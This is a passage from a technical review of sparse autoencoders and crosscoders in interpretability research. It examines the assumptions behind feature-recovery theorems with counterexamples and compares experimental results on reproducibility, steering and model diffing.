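For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents and weighted each at a fixed fraction of the next larger one. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest prefix a weight of 0.32, did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on classification with few latents, feature splitting, and how selectively the removal of latents affects one concept. Absorption stayed low. Larger weights did better on a related test of removing unwanted concepts, and the researchers could not explain why.

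Matryoshka SAEs also do well on larger-scale synthetic data, despite their hedging. In SynthSAEBench, where the SAE has a quarter as many latents as there are features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents by both decoder direction and firing pattern, while SAEs based on matching pursuit had the best reconstruction. These rankings held when they varied the correlations, firing rates and depth of the hierarchy. With stronger correlations, the SAEs explained more variance but their latents were slightly less accurate as classifiers, as expected from hedging.

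## What the feature-recovery theorems assume

The true features are identifiable if every autoencoder that minimises the training loss has them as its latents, in any order. If decoder lengths are unconstrained and nothing else fixes the scale, at most the features' directions are identifiable.

A proof of identifiability has to show that the true features minimise the loss and that nothing else does. In the toy models of absorption and hedging, mixed latents had a lower loss than the true features. Most of the theorems below avoid this by assuming that features almost never occur together. Even a complete proof would not show that training reaches the minimum.

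### One feature at a time

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a tied SAE without biases, trained on squared error alone with no sparsity penalty. Each true feature is independently zero with probability S and otherwise positive. The recovery theorems apply as S approaches 1, when almost every nonzero input contains a single feature. They also assume that no two true features have a positive dot product.

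If each latent's vector is a true feature f_i, ReLU recovers any feature that occurs alone, as it did for the three features 120 degrees apart. The reconstruction is exact, and the true features minimise the loss.

This step also assumes that features have length one, which is not stated in the theorem. If f_i has length 2 and strength t, the code is 4t and the reconstruction is four times too long. A unit-length latent in the same direction corrects the reconstruction, but its code is 2t, so the SAE recovers the feature's strength only up to a scale factor.

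The condition on dot products is more restrictive. In m dimensions, at most 2m non-zero vectors can have no positive dot products with one another, so the theorem covers at most twice as many features as dimensions. SynthSAEBench has 21 times as many features as dimensions. Cui and colleagues' own synthetic test has 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the limit is 40.

According to a second theorem, the solution is unique when there are as many latents as features. A small example contradicts this. Let the true features be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and place four unit-length latents along the diagonals. The input (1, 0) activates two of the latents at about 0.71 each, and their contributions add up to exactly (1, 0). The same happens for the other three features, so the error is zero even though no latent matches a true feature.

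An L1 penalty would exclude this solution, because the codes sum to 1.41 instead of 1. TopK with k = 1 would also exclude it, but k = 2 would not. The uniqueness claim therefore fails because the analysis left out sparsity pressure. Sparsity pressure favours the true features here only because they occur alone. In the earlier experiment, where x and y features always occurred in pairs, the L1 penalty favoured the diagonals.

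### Shrinking and vanishing features

The ICLR 2026 version of the paper adds a theorem that, at any level of sparsity, a tied SAE with the true directions still minimises the loss if the overlapping features form opposite pairs or polygons. Two examples show the codes such an SAE would produce. The errors in the last column follow from the same numbers.

| True features | True strengths | Codes | Squared error |
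|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0 |
| Three in a plane, 120° apart | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.03 |

Cui and colleagues call these effects feature shrinking and feature vanishing. They differ from the shrinkage discussed earlier, which comes from the L1 penalty.

In the first example, the second and third features cancel in the activation itself, which is (0.5, 0.2). Strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation, so no encoder could recover the original strengths. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the general point that exact reconstruction and a correct dictionary do not guarantee correct codes.

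In the second example, equal amounts of all three features cancel, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would give the same activation. Cancellation therefore accounts for 0.3 of the loss in each strength. The tied encoder loses a further 0.1 from the first strength and 0.2 from the second, which a search over codes could have avoided. O'Neill and colleagues proved that one-pass encoders have this kind of gap in general.

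The theorem for any sparsity is too strong as stated. When two of the three features 120 degrees apart occur together at strength 1, the tied encoder reconstructs only half of their sum, with a squared error of 0.25. Four latents at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reconstruct every point in the plane. The same construction works in any number of dimensions, so an SAE with at least twice as many latents as dimensions can always reach zero error with a dictionary that doesn't depend on the features. The examples still correctly describe a tied SAE that has the true directions.

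### The reweighted loss

The squared error of the codes can be much larger than that of the reconstruction. In the first example, it is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, while the reconstruction is perfect. Cui and colleagues try to narrow this gap by giving less weight in the reconstruction error to coordinates in which features interfere. In the first example, the second coordinate gets a smaller weight because it contains only the difference between two features.

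Reweighting can't restore the strengths that cancelled. It also can't rule out a meaningless dictionary with zero error, because the error stays zero under any positive weights. It can change the result only when the SAE can't reach zero error, as is the case for TopK SAEs on real activations.

The main experiment used TopK SAEs with k = 32 on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M. Cui and colleagues derived the weights from variances, assuming that higher variance indicates a coordinate with less interference. They then measured how well a description of each latent predicted when it fires. Without reweighting, prediction accuracy was between 71.6% and 79.5%. Reweighting improved it in every layer, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. When the weight was the square root of the variance, the average gain was 1.4 points, and accuracy fell slightly in two layers. The results have no error bars, and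 they measure how easy the latents are to describe, not whether they are the true features.

Reweighting also did better in a test on an image model. But the weights and the evaluation both used the share of a unit's top images that belong to one class, so some of the improvement comes from using the same measure for both.

On synthetic data, Cui and colleagues counted how many true features activated each latent. The count fell with sparser features, a sparse activation function and more latents. In an earlier version of the paper, they called these three conditions necessary and sufficient, but the experiment shows only that each one helps.

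### The error bound for overlapping features

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) allow positive overlap and an untied encoder, still without biases. They assume that true features have length one and non-negative strengths. Their theory also covers transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers at once.

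They replace the full loss with a sum of the errors on each feature alone. Feature i has the weight q_i, the probability that it occurs alone times its mean squared strength. For n features, this approximation is off by at most

n²C(1 − S)²,

where C is the largest squared error on any input. The theorem allows 1 − S to be as high as 1/n, but there the bound equals C, which is no information, since an average error can't exceed the largest one. At a tenth of that rate the bound is 0.01C, but about 90% of inputs contain no feature at all. The paper's benchmark has 1,000 features and S = 0.99, so about ten features are active at once, well outside the range of the theorem.

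The simplified loss is piecewise biconvex. As long as the set of features each latent fires on doesn't change, the loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is fixed.

The recovery bound applies when the encoder and decoder are both set to the true directions. If M is the largest dot product between two features, the simplified loss is at most n²M²(q_1 + … + q_n).

For two features with a positive overlap M, the actual error is easy to compute. The input f_1 gives codes of 1 and M, where the 1 relies on unit length. The reconstruction is f_1 + M·f_2, which has a squared error of M². The same holds for f_2, so the loss is

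M²(q_1 + q_2),

and the theorem's bound is four times as large. For the earlier directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), M is 0.6. The error per feature is 0.36, and the bound allows 1.44, which is worse than the error of 1 from an SAE that outputs nothing. In general, the bound improves on an empty output only if M is below 1/n. For the benchmark's 1,000 features with M = 0.1, it is 10,000 times the loss of an empty output.

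The error of M² is also avoidable. As shown earlier, an untied encoder that cancels the overlap gives zero error with the same decoder, and so does TopK with k = 1, which drops the smaller code. Tang and colleagues describe the encoder equal to the true directions as a global minimum, but it isn't one with ReLU and two overlapping features.

The feature-recovery theorems establish that the simplified loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs every feature that occurs alone. Many dictionaries can meet this condition, and the paper shows one that reconstructs four features almost perfectly without matching any of them.

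### Points where training might stop

Tang and colleagues also look for partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss. In their example, the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1) with equal weights. One latent has the encoder vector (1, 1) and the decoder vector (½, ½), and the other is dead. Each feature has a squared error of ½, and changing either vector alone doesn't lower the total error, at least while the latent still fires on both features.

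A theorem extends this to every way an encoder can divide the features among latents, provided some latent gets more than one feature. But the example depends on equal weights. If q_1 = 2 and q_2 = 1, the best decoder vector for the encoder (1, 1) is (⅔, ⅓), and the best encoder vector for that decoder is (1.2, 0.6). Each further round doubles the ratio between the two components, so the latent keeps turning towards f_1 and the process never stops at a mixture. The second latent stays dead, so one feature still has no latent.

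Feature anchoring, the proposed remedy, pulls some latents towards known feature directions. On the paper's benchmark, it raised a TopK SAE's recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6%, but ReLU SAEs recovered 0% with or without it. A feature counts as recovered only if an encoder vector has a similarity of at least 0.95 with it. In the two-feature example, the untied encoder gives perfect codes even though its vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with the true features, so a low score does not prove that the decoder is wrong.

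### Controlling how often a latent fires

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, first released in 2025, prove recovery for a training algorithm instead of describing the minima of a loss. They believe theirs is the first such guarantee for SAEs. Each input in their model is a non-negative sum of a few features, so features can occur together. Latent i contributes

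a_i·w_i·ReLU(w_i·x + b_i),

apart from a shared shift of the input. The encoder and decoder have the same direction w_i, and a separate output scale a_i makes a unit-norm constraint unnecessary.

Gradient descent trains the directions and scales but not the biases. The algorithm lowers a latent's bias when the latent fires more often than a target rate, and raises it when the latent almost never fires. According to the theory, a latent learns a feature of frequency f in d dimensions if its firing rate p satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

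f ≲ p ≲ min(√f, d·f).

For example, if 3 of 65,536 features are active per input, f is about 0.005%. In 64 dimensions, the firing rate can be as high as about 0.3%, and in 1,024 dimensions about 0.7%. In synthetic experiments, the range of workable rates also narrowed when more features shared fewer dimensions. Since nobody knows the frequencies in a language model, the practical version of the algorithm gives groups of latents different target rates, from 10% down to 0.01%. The proof covers the basic method of adapting biases.

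This result depends on the bias, which blocks interference that the encoders without biases let through. But the strengths can be wrong even when the direction is recovered. If w_i equals a unit-length feature, the bias is −0.6 and the output scale is 2.5, a feature of strength 1 correctly contributes 1, but a feature of strength 2 contributes 3.5 instead of 2.

### Variation within reasoning

These theorems all assign one direction to each feature. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that SAEs split features with two or more dimensions across several latents. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that sparsity can suppress such features almost entirely.

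The theorems assume that the activation on a piece of reasoning text is a cue plus Gaussian noise. The cue, such as the word "wait", always has direction v_1 and strength a. The noise is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of b². All k directions are orthonormal, and the decoder contains exactly these directions.

The L1 penalty shrinks the cue and each direction of the variation by the usual λ/2, but the variation's typical size in any one direction is only b/√(k − 1). With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue keeps 81% of its squared length however many dimensions the variation has. The variation keeps about 15% of its squared length with 100 dimensions and 0.04% with 900.

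Ma and colleagues also analyse TopK with K active latents. The cue survives if it is larger than most individual directions of the variation. The share of the variation that survives is at most

K(2 log(2(k − 1)) + 2)/(k − 1),

or 19% for K = 10 and 900 dimensions. Both rules therefore favour the cue, but the exponential decay is specific to L1. It also depends on keeping b fixed as dimensions are added. If every direction kept its own size instead, L1 would retain the same share in any number of dimensions.

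Both proofs use the fact that the decoder vectors are perpendicular and have unit length to treat each direction separately. The L1 result depends on the unit length. If the decoder vectors for the variation had length 10 under a plain L1 penalty, the amount lost per direction would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and about 60% of the 900-dimensional variation would survive.

The Gaussian assumption matters more than the number of dimensions. If each piece of reasoning used only one of the 900 directions, at strength 1, the average squared size along each direction would be the same as before, but L1 would keep 81% of the variation, the same share as it keeps of the cue. High-dimensional variation is hard for an SAE only if many directions are active at once. Real reasoning text may have recurring patterns that training could assign to separate latents, although no single latent would then represent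 reasoning as a whole.

Ma and colleagues call their theory motivational and don't claim it describes SAE training. They tested latents that fired more strongly on reasoning text than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each combination, between 45% and 90% of these latents activated when they inserted a few associated tokens into non-reasoning text. A language model then constructed counterexamples for the remaining latents it analysed, and none met the paper's criteria for a reasoning feature. This is good evidence that the usual selection method finds many latents that respond to cues. It doesn't show that sparsity is the cause, which would require comparing SAEs with different levels of sparsity.

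### The assumptions side by side

Only the theorem by Chen and colleagues describes the solution that training reaches. Cui and colleagues describe minima, and Tang and colleagues describe minima and possible stopping points. Neither analysis guarantees that gradient descent finds a global minimum. Ma and colleagues describe the best codes for a decoder that is already correct.

| Result | Data | Decoder | Encoder | Conclusion | Premise that carries it |
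|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, extreme sparsity | Independent features with no positive dot products | Tied; unit-length features needed but not stated | ReLU or TopK, no bias | True features minimise the error | One feature per input |
| Cui and colleagues, any sparsity | Opposite pairs or polygons | Tied | Same | Codes shrink or vanish | Encoder equal to the true directions |
| Tang and colleagues | Unit-length features with overlap up to M | Set to the true directions | Set to the true directions, no bias | Error at most n²M² times the total weight | One feature per input, and M below 1/n for a useful bound |
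| Chen and colleagues | Sparse non-negative sums | Tied direction, free scale | ReLU with controlled biases | Training recovers all feature directions | Firing rates close enough to feature frequencies |
| Ma and colleagues | One cue plus Gaussian variation | Perpendicular, unit length | Best signed codes under L1, or the K largest | Cue survives, variation mostly does not | Variation spread over many directions at once |

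## Evidence from autoencoders trained on real networks

Since the true features of a language model are unknown, researchers check whether training from different random starting weights (seeds) produces the same latents. They also test steering, adding a latent's decoder vector to the network's activations and observing how the output changes. These tests show that the encoder nonlinearity affects what an SAE learns. The evidence on decoder length is weaker because most studies change it together with something else.

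### Penalising the weights

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the encoder and decoder weights to the usual SAE loss. This penalty is either the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1) or the sum of their squares (L2), and is separate from any penalty on the codes.

With unit-norm decoder vectors, the L2 version affects only the encoder, because the squared entries of each decoder vector add up to 1 and contribute a constant to the penalty. The L1 version still affects the decoder, because the absolute values of a unit vector's entries in 784 dimensions can add up to anything between 1 and 28. This version favours decoder vectors with a few large entries and the rest near zero.

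Fixing the decoder's length at one changes the effect of the L2 penalty, as a calculation for one latent shows. Suppose a feature has strength t with probability p, the encoder and decoder both point along it, and the penalty has coefficient μ. If the decoder has length one and the encoder has length s, the average loss is pt²(1 − s)² + μs². This is lowest when the latent reconstructs a share pt²/(pt² + μ) of the feature. If both lengths are free, the best share is 1 − μ/(pt²), or zero if that is negative.

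| pt²/μ | Share reconstructed, unit-norm decoder | Share reconstructed, free lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The penalty eliminates latents for rare or weak features when decoder vectors can have any length, but only weakens them when decoder vectors have unit norm. Under TopK, however, a weakened latent may no longer be among the k largest. It then stops contributing to the reconstruction, and the penalty can shrink its encoder to zero.

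### Agreement on handwritten digits

Jedryszek and Crook first trained SAEs on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The SAEs had 1,568 latents and an L1 penalty on the codes. Half of the configurations combined a unit-norm decoder with tied initialisation, in which the encoder and decoder start with the same weights but can then diverge.

The comparison covered three seeds. A latent's decoder has a match if its cosine similarity with some decoder vector from another seed exceeds 0.7. A latent is strictly shared if one-to-one matching on encoder vectors and one-to-one matching on decoder vectors both pair it with the same latent, and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7. The last column covers only "alive" latents, meaning those whose own encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

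| Tied start and unit-norm decoder | Weight penalty | Mean best cosine | Decoder has a match | Strictly shared, alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 0.24 | 3.6% | 0% |
| Yes | None | 0.48 | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| No | L1 | 0.33 | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Yes | L1 | 0.55 | 51.6% | 14.1% |
| No | L2 | 0.51 | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| Yes | L2 | 0.39 | 42.9% | 22.5% |

Without a weight penalty, tied initialisation and the unit-norm decoder together raised decoder matches from 3.6% to 48.3%. The experiment can't separate their effects, because no configuration used only one of them.

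Strict sharing stayed below 2% until the experimenters added a weight penalty, so the differences were mainly in the encoders. This may be because encoder weights along directions in which the images hardly vary have little effect on the codes, so training can leave those weights near their random starting values. A weight penalty shrinks them.

The L2 penalty lowered the mean cosine of the constrained SAEs even though it increased strict sharing, probably because the mean includes latents that the penalty disabled.

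### Agreement and steering on Pythia

The language-model experiments used layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small model with 512-dimensional activations. All of these SAEs had tied initialisation and unit-norm decoders, so the experiments tested the weight penalty but not the effect of the unit-norm constraint.

For TopK SAEs, the L2 penalty raised strict sharing among alive latents from below 2% to about 35%. The share of alive latents with a decoder match rose from below 10% to about 50%. But at k = 40, the penalty cut the number of alive latents from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of strictly shared latents therefore rose by a much smaller factor than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

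To test steering, the experimenters sampled 300 alive latents from each of two SAEs with k = 40. A language model described each latent where it could. The experimenters then steered each described latent on three prompts, and GPT-5.1 judged whether the text had moved towards the description.

| | No weight penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with a valid description | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
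| Successful steering | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |
| Correlation between interpretability score and steering success | 0.060 | 0.144 |

Interpretability scores, which measure how well the descriptions predict when latents fire, had a similar distribution in both SAEs. The success rate roughly doubled, but only among latents with a description. If all 115 undescribed latents were counted as failures, the rate with the penalty would be 8.0%. The correlation became statistically significant but remained weak.

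Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer latents, and that an unpenalised SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they didn't train one. At k = 40, the average absolute cosine between alive decoder vectors was almost the same with the penalty (0.042) as without it (0.043), so the improvement in steering doesn't come from the decoder vectors being closer to perpendicular.

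### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports much higher agreement between SAEs trained without a weight penalty. Its results come from 96 TopK SAEs with k = 64 and 16,384 latents, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent's decoder vector had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other SAEs, compared with less than 10% for the unpenalised Pythia SAEs. The two studies used different models, layers and training setups, so neither figure describes SAEs in general.

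The experimenters called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The proportions depended strongly on the encoder:

| Encoder | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

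The training procedure normalised the decoder vectors, so differences in the decoder constraint don't explain these results. ReLU gave the most reproducible latents but the worst reconstruction. But reproducible latents can still be wrong. In the toy models of absorption, the L1 penalty favours the same incorrect solution regardless of the seed.

Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, and removing them had much less effect on reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. Their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. More training reduced their number, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

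The individual directions changed between seeds but occupied largely the same subspace, so different SAEs seem to describe the same region of activation space with different vectors. A toy model with 100 features in 32 dimensions showed a similar pattern. TopK SAEs reliably recovered the 80 features in general position, but the other 20, which all lay in one plane, reappeared only about 25% of the time.

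Rotation within the plane can't fully explain that low rate. Four latents spaced evenly around a plane would put one within 45 degrees of every direction in it, which is close enough to count as a match. The SAEs' latents in the plane must also have been too few, unevenly spaced or mixed with directions from outside it.

### Large synthetic benchmarks

SynthSAEBench has known features but is closer in size to a real network than most toy models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso vary its correlations, firing rates, hierarchy depth, number of dimensions and spread of feature strengths. In the standard version, 10,880 of the 16,384 features belong to hierarchies, and features with the same parent never fire together.

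The true features have length one, and their average strengths range only from 4 to 5 before the hierarchy rescales some of them. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about concepts whose contributions differ greatly in size.

No SAE classified the true features as well as logistic regression trained on the true labels, which reached an F1 score of 0.974. The best SAE, a Matryoshka SAE, had an average F1 score of about 0.88. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but caused more false activations.

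Reducing the number of dimensions, which made features overlap more, improved the reconstruction of matching pursuit SAEs but made their latents match the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit exploits the overlaps, which may help explain why simple encoders are hard to outperform. The experiment used matching pursuit throughout training, so the poor latents reflect its effect on the decoder as well as on the codes.

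When the strengths of individual features varied more widely, decoder recovery improved but F1 scores fell, because weak activations became harder to distinguish from interference. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered the directions best in this setting. A toy model with fixed strengths would not show this change in ranking.

The rankings also depend on the training setup. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran the same benchmark with the settings from its own synthetic experiments and found that TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst. At k = 100, the average best cosine was 0.825 for TopK and 0.375 for Matryoshka. These scores aren't directly comparable with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's because only theirs required one-to-one matching.

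### When decoder length is a measurement

Decoder length has a meaning in crosscoders that it lacks in an ordinary SAE. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) to find features shared between layers or models. Each latent has one code but a separate decoder vector for every layer or model. A decoder vector with length close to zero suggests that the feature is absent from that layer or model.

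For two models A and B, the sparsity penalty on latent i is

λz_i(‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖).

Fixing both decoder lengths at one would make every feature look equally present in both models. Fixing their sum would be harmless, because rescaling a latent changes both lengths by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. However, the ratio depends on how the experimenter scales the activations of each model or layer. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations separately before comparing layers.

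In an 18-layer model, most features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually in the layers around it. The researchers also used a crosscoder with a million latents to compare the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model, the version before fine-tuning. The ratios of feature strength between the two models formed three clusters: shared features, features specific to Sonnet, and features specific to the base model. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 specific features, and most of these were hard to interpret.

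### How an L1 penalty can hide a shared feature

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many of these apparently specific features can be artefacts, and described two causes.

The first, complete shrinkage, is an extreme form of the shrinkage in ordinary SAEs. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 in a chat model and 0.3 in its base model. With squared error and λ = 0.6, the optimal contributions are each shorter by λ/2 = 0.3, which leaves 0.7 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The feature then appears to exist only in the chat model.

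A penalty on the joint length, √(‖d^A‖² + ‖d^B‖²), would shrink both contributions by the same proportion in this example. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a joint length doesn't produce model-specific features, which is why crosscoders add the lengths separately.

The second cause is latent decoupling. One shared latent with decoder lengths (1, 1) gives the same L1 penalty and reconstruction as two latents with lengths (1, 0) and (0, 1) that fire together, so the loss does not favour the shared latent. BatchTopK does, because the shared latent uses one of the available places instead of two.

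Minder and colleagues test for both problems by scaling a latent's contribution in the chat model to best fit the base model's activations. They divide this scaling factor by the corresponding one for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. One version of the test uses the crosscoder's reconstruction to detect decoupling, and another uses its error to detect complete shrinkage.

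They called a latent "chat-only" if its base decoder vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat decoder vector. On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the test gave these results:

| Crosscoder | Chat-only latents | False, with a ratio above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) |
| BatchTopK | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |

Across five pairs of models, 49.5% to 98.3% of the L1 crosscoders' apparently specific latents were false. For the BatchTopK crosscoders, the figure was at most 13.4%, though they found no such latents in two of the pairs.

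A causal test on Gemma supported this. The experimenters added latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result and compared its predictions with the original chat model's. Over the early tokens of a response, adding the BatchTopK latents with the highest relative chat lengths closed 50% of the gap, while adding an equally large group with lower relative lengths closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, relative length didn't identify the more important latents. Using all latents closed 78% of the gap with either crosscoder, so they captured the difference between the models equally well but organised it differently.

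Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK ranks each latent by its code multiplied by the sum of its decoder lengths, so rescaling a latent doesn't affect its selection. They still found the starting length of the decoder vectors crucial for convergence. They used 0.05 for L1 and 1 for BatchTopK, but BatchTopK needed 0.3 on the larger Llama 3.1 8B.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues propose a different correction for model-specific latents that fire too often and on unrelated inputs. In their toy model, this happened when latents were scarce. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, so a model-specific latent has to represent more to be equally useful. They force about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to have identical decoder vectors in both models, and give them a sparsity penalty 0.1 to 0.2 times that of the other latents. These latents represent much of what the models share, and most of the remaining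 model-specific latents became interpretable.

Relative length is still a common test. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes it as the standard way to judge specificity after training, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies it to a baseline with designated shared latents.

### Comparing codes, setting thresholds and steering

In an ordinary SAE with free decoder lengths, codes from different latents are comparable only after multiplying each code by its latent's decoder length. Even then, the comparison shows which latent contributes more to the activation, and that latent doesn't necessarily have more influence on the network's output.

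The same applies to thresholds shared by all latents. With a threshold of 0.5, a code of 0.3 is too small on its own but passes if multiplied by a decoder length of 2. Minder and colleagues multiply by decoder length both during training and when applying the threshold afterwards. A threshold set at a fixed share of each latent's own largest code doesn't need this correction, because rescaling a latent changes its codes and its threshold by the same factor.

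Steering adds αd to the activations, where d is the latent's decoder vector and α is the steering coefficient. Jedryszek and Crook used α = 5 for every latent. Because their decoder vectors had length one, every intervention had length 5. If the decoder vectors had not been normalised, and two of them had lengths 0.2 and 3, the same coefficient would have produced interventions of length 1 and 15. Setting α to a multiple of the latent's typical code avoids this problem, because the product of code and decoder vector doesn't depend on normalisation.

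Decoder vectors of equal length don't necessarily have equal effects. Jedryszek and Crook also tried scaling the intervention to the size of the activations, which gave the best average ratings from the judge, while a fixed α more often produced large changes. A third option was to aim for a set change in the latent's pre-activation. If e and d are the latent's encoder and decoder vectors, adding αd changes the pre-activation by α(e·d), so halving the encoder's length doubles the α needed, even when the decoder has unit norm.

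### Comparisons still missing

None of these studies compares the latents of language-model SAEs that differ only in whether they use unit-norm decoders or a norm-weighted penalty. Anthropic changed other parts of training along with the penalty, and the MNIST experiment also changed the initialisation. A proper comparison would need several seeds for each version, because latents can differ between seeds even when nothing else changes.

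Several narrower comparisons are also missing:

- TopK SAEs with unit-norm decoders, with free lengths, and with free lengths but latents ranked by code times length.
- Tied and untied encoders with the same nonlinearity, L0 and seeds, compared by both reproducibility and steering. The tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed patterns resembling absorption, but that experiment didn't measure either outcome.
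- SynthSAEBench runs that change only the decoder constraint, on features whose typical strengths differ by a factor of ten or more.
- L1 crosscoders that penalise separate and joint decoder lengths, checked with Minder and colleagues' test. They tried the joint length only for ranking latents in BatchTopK, where it didn't find more genuinely chat-specific latents.
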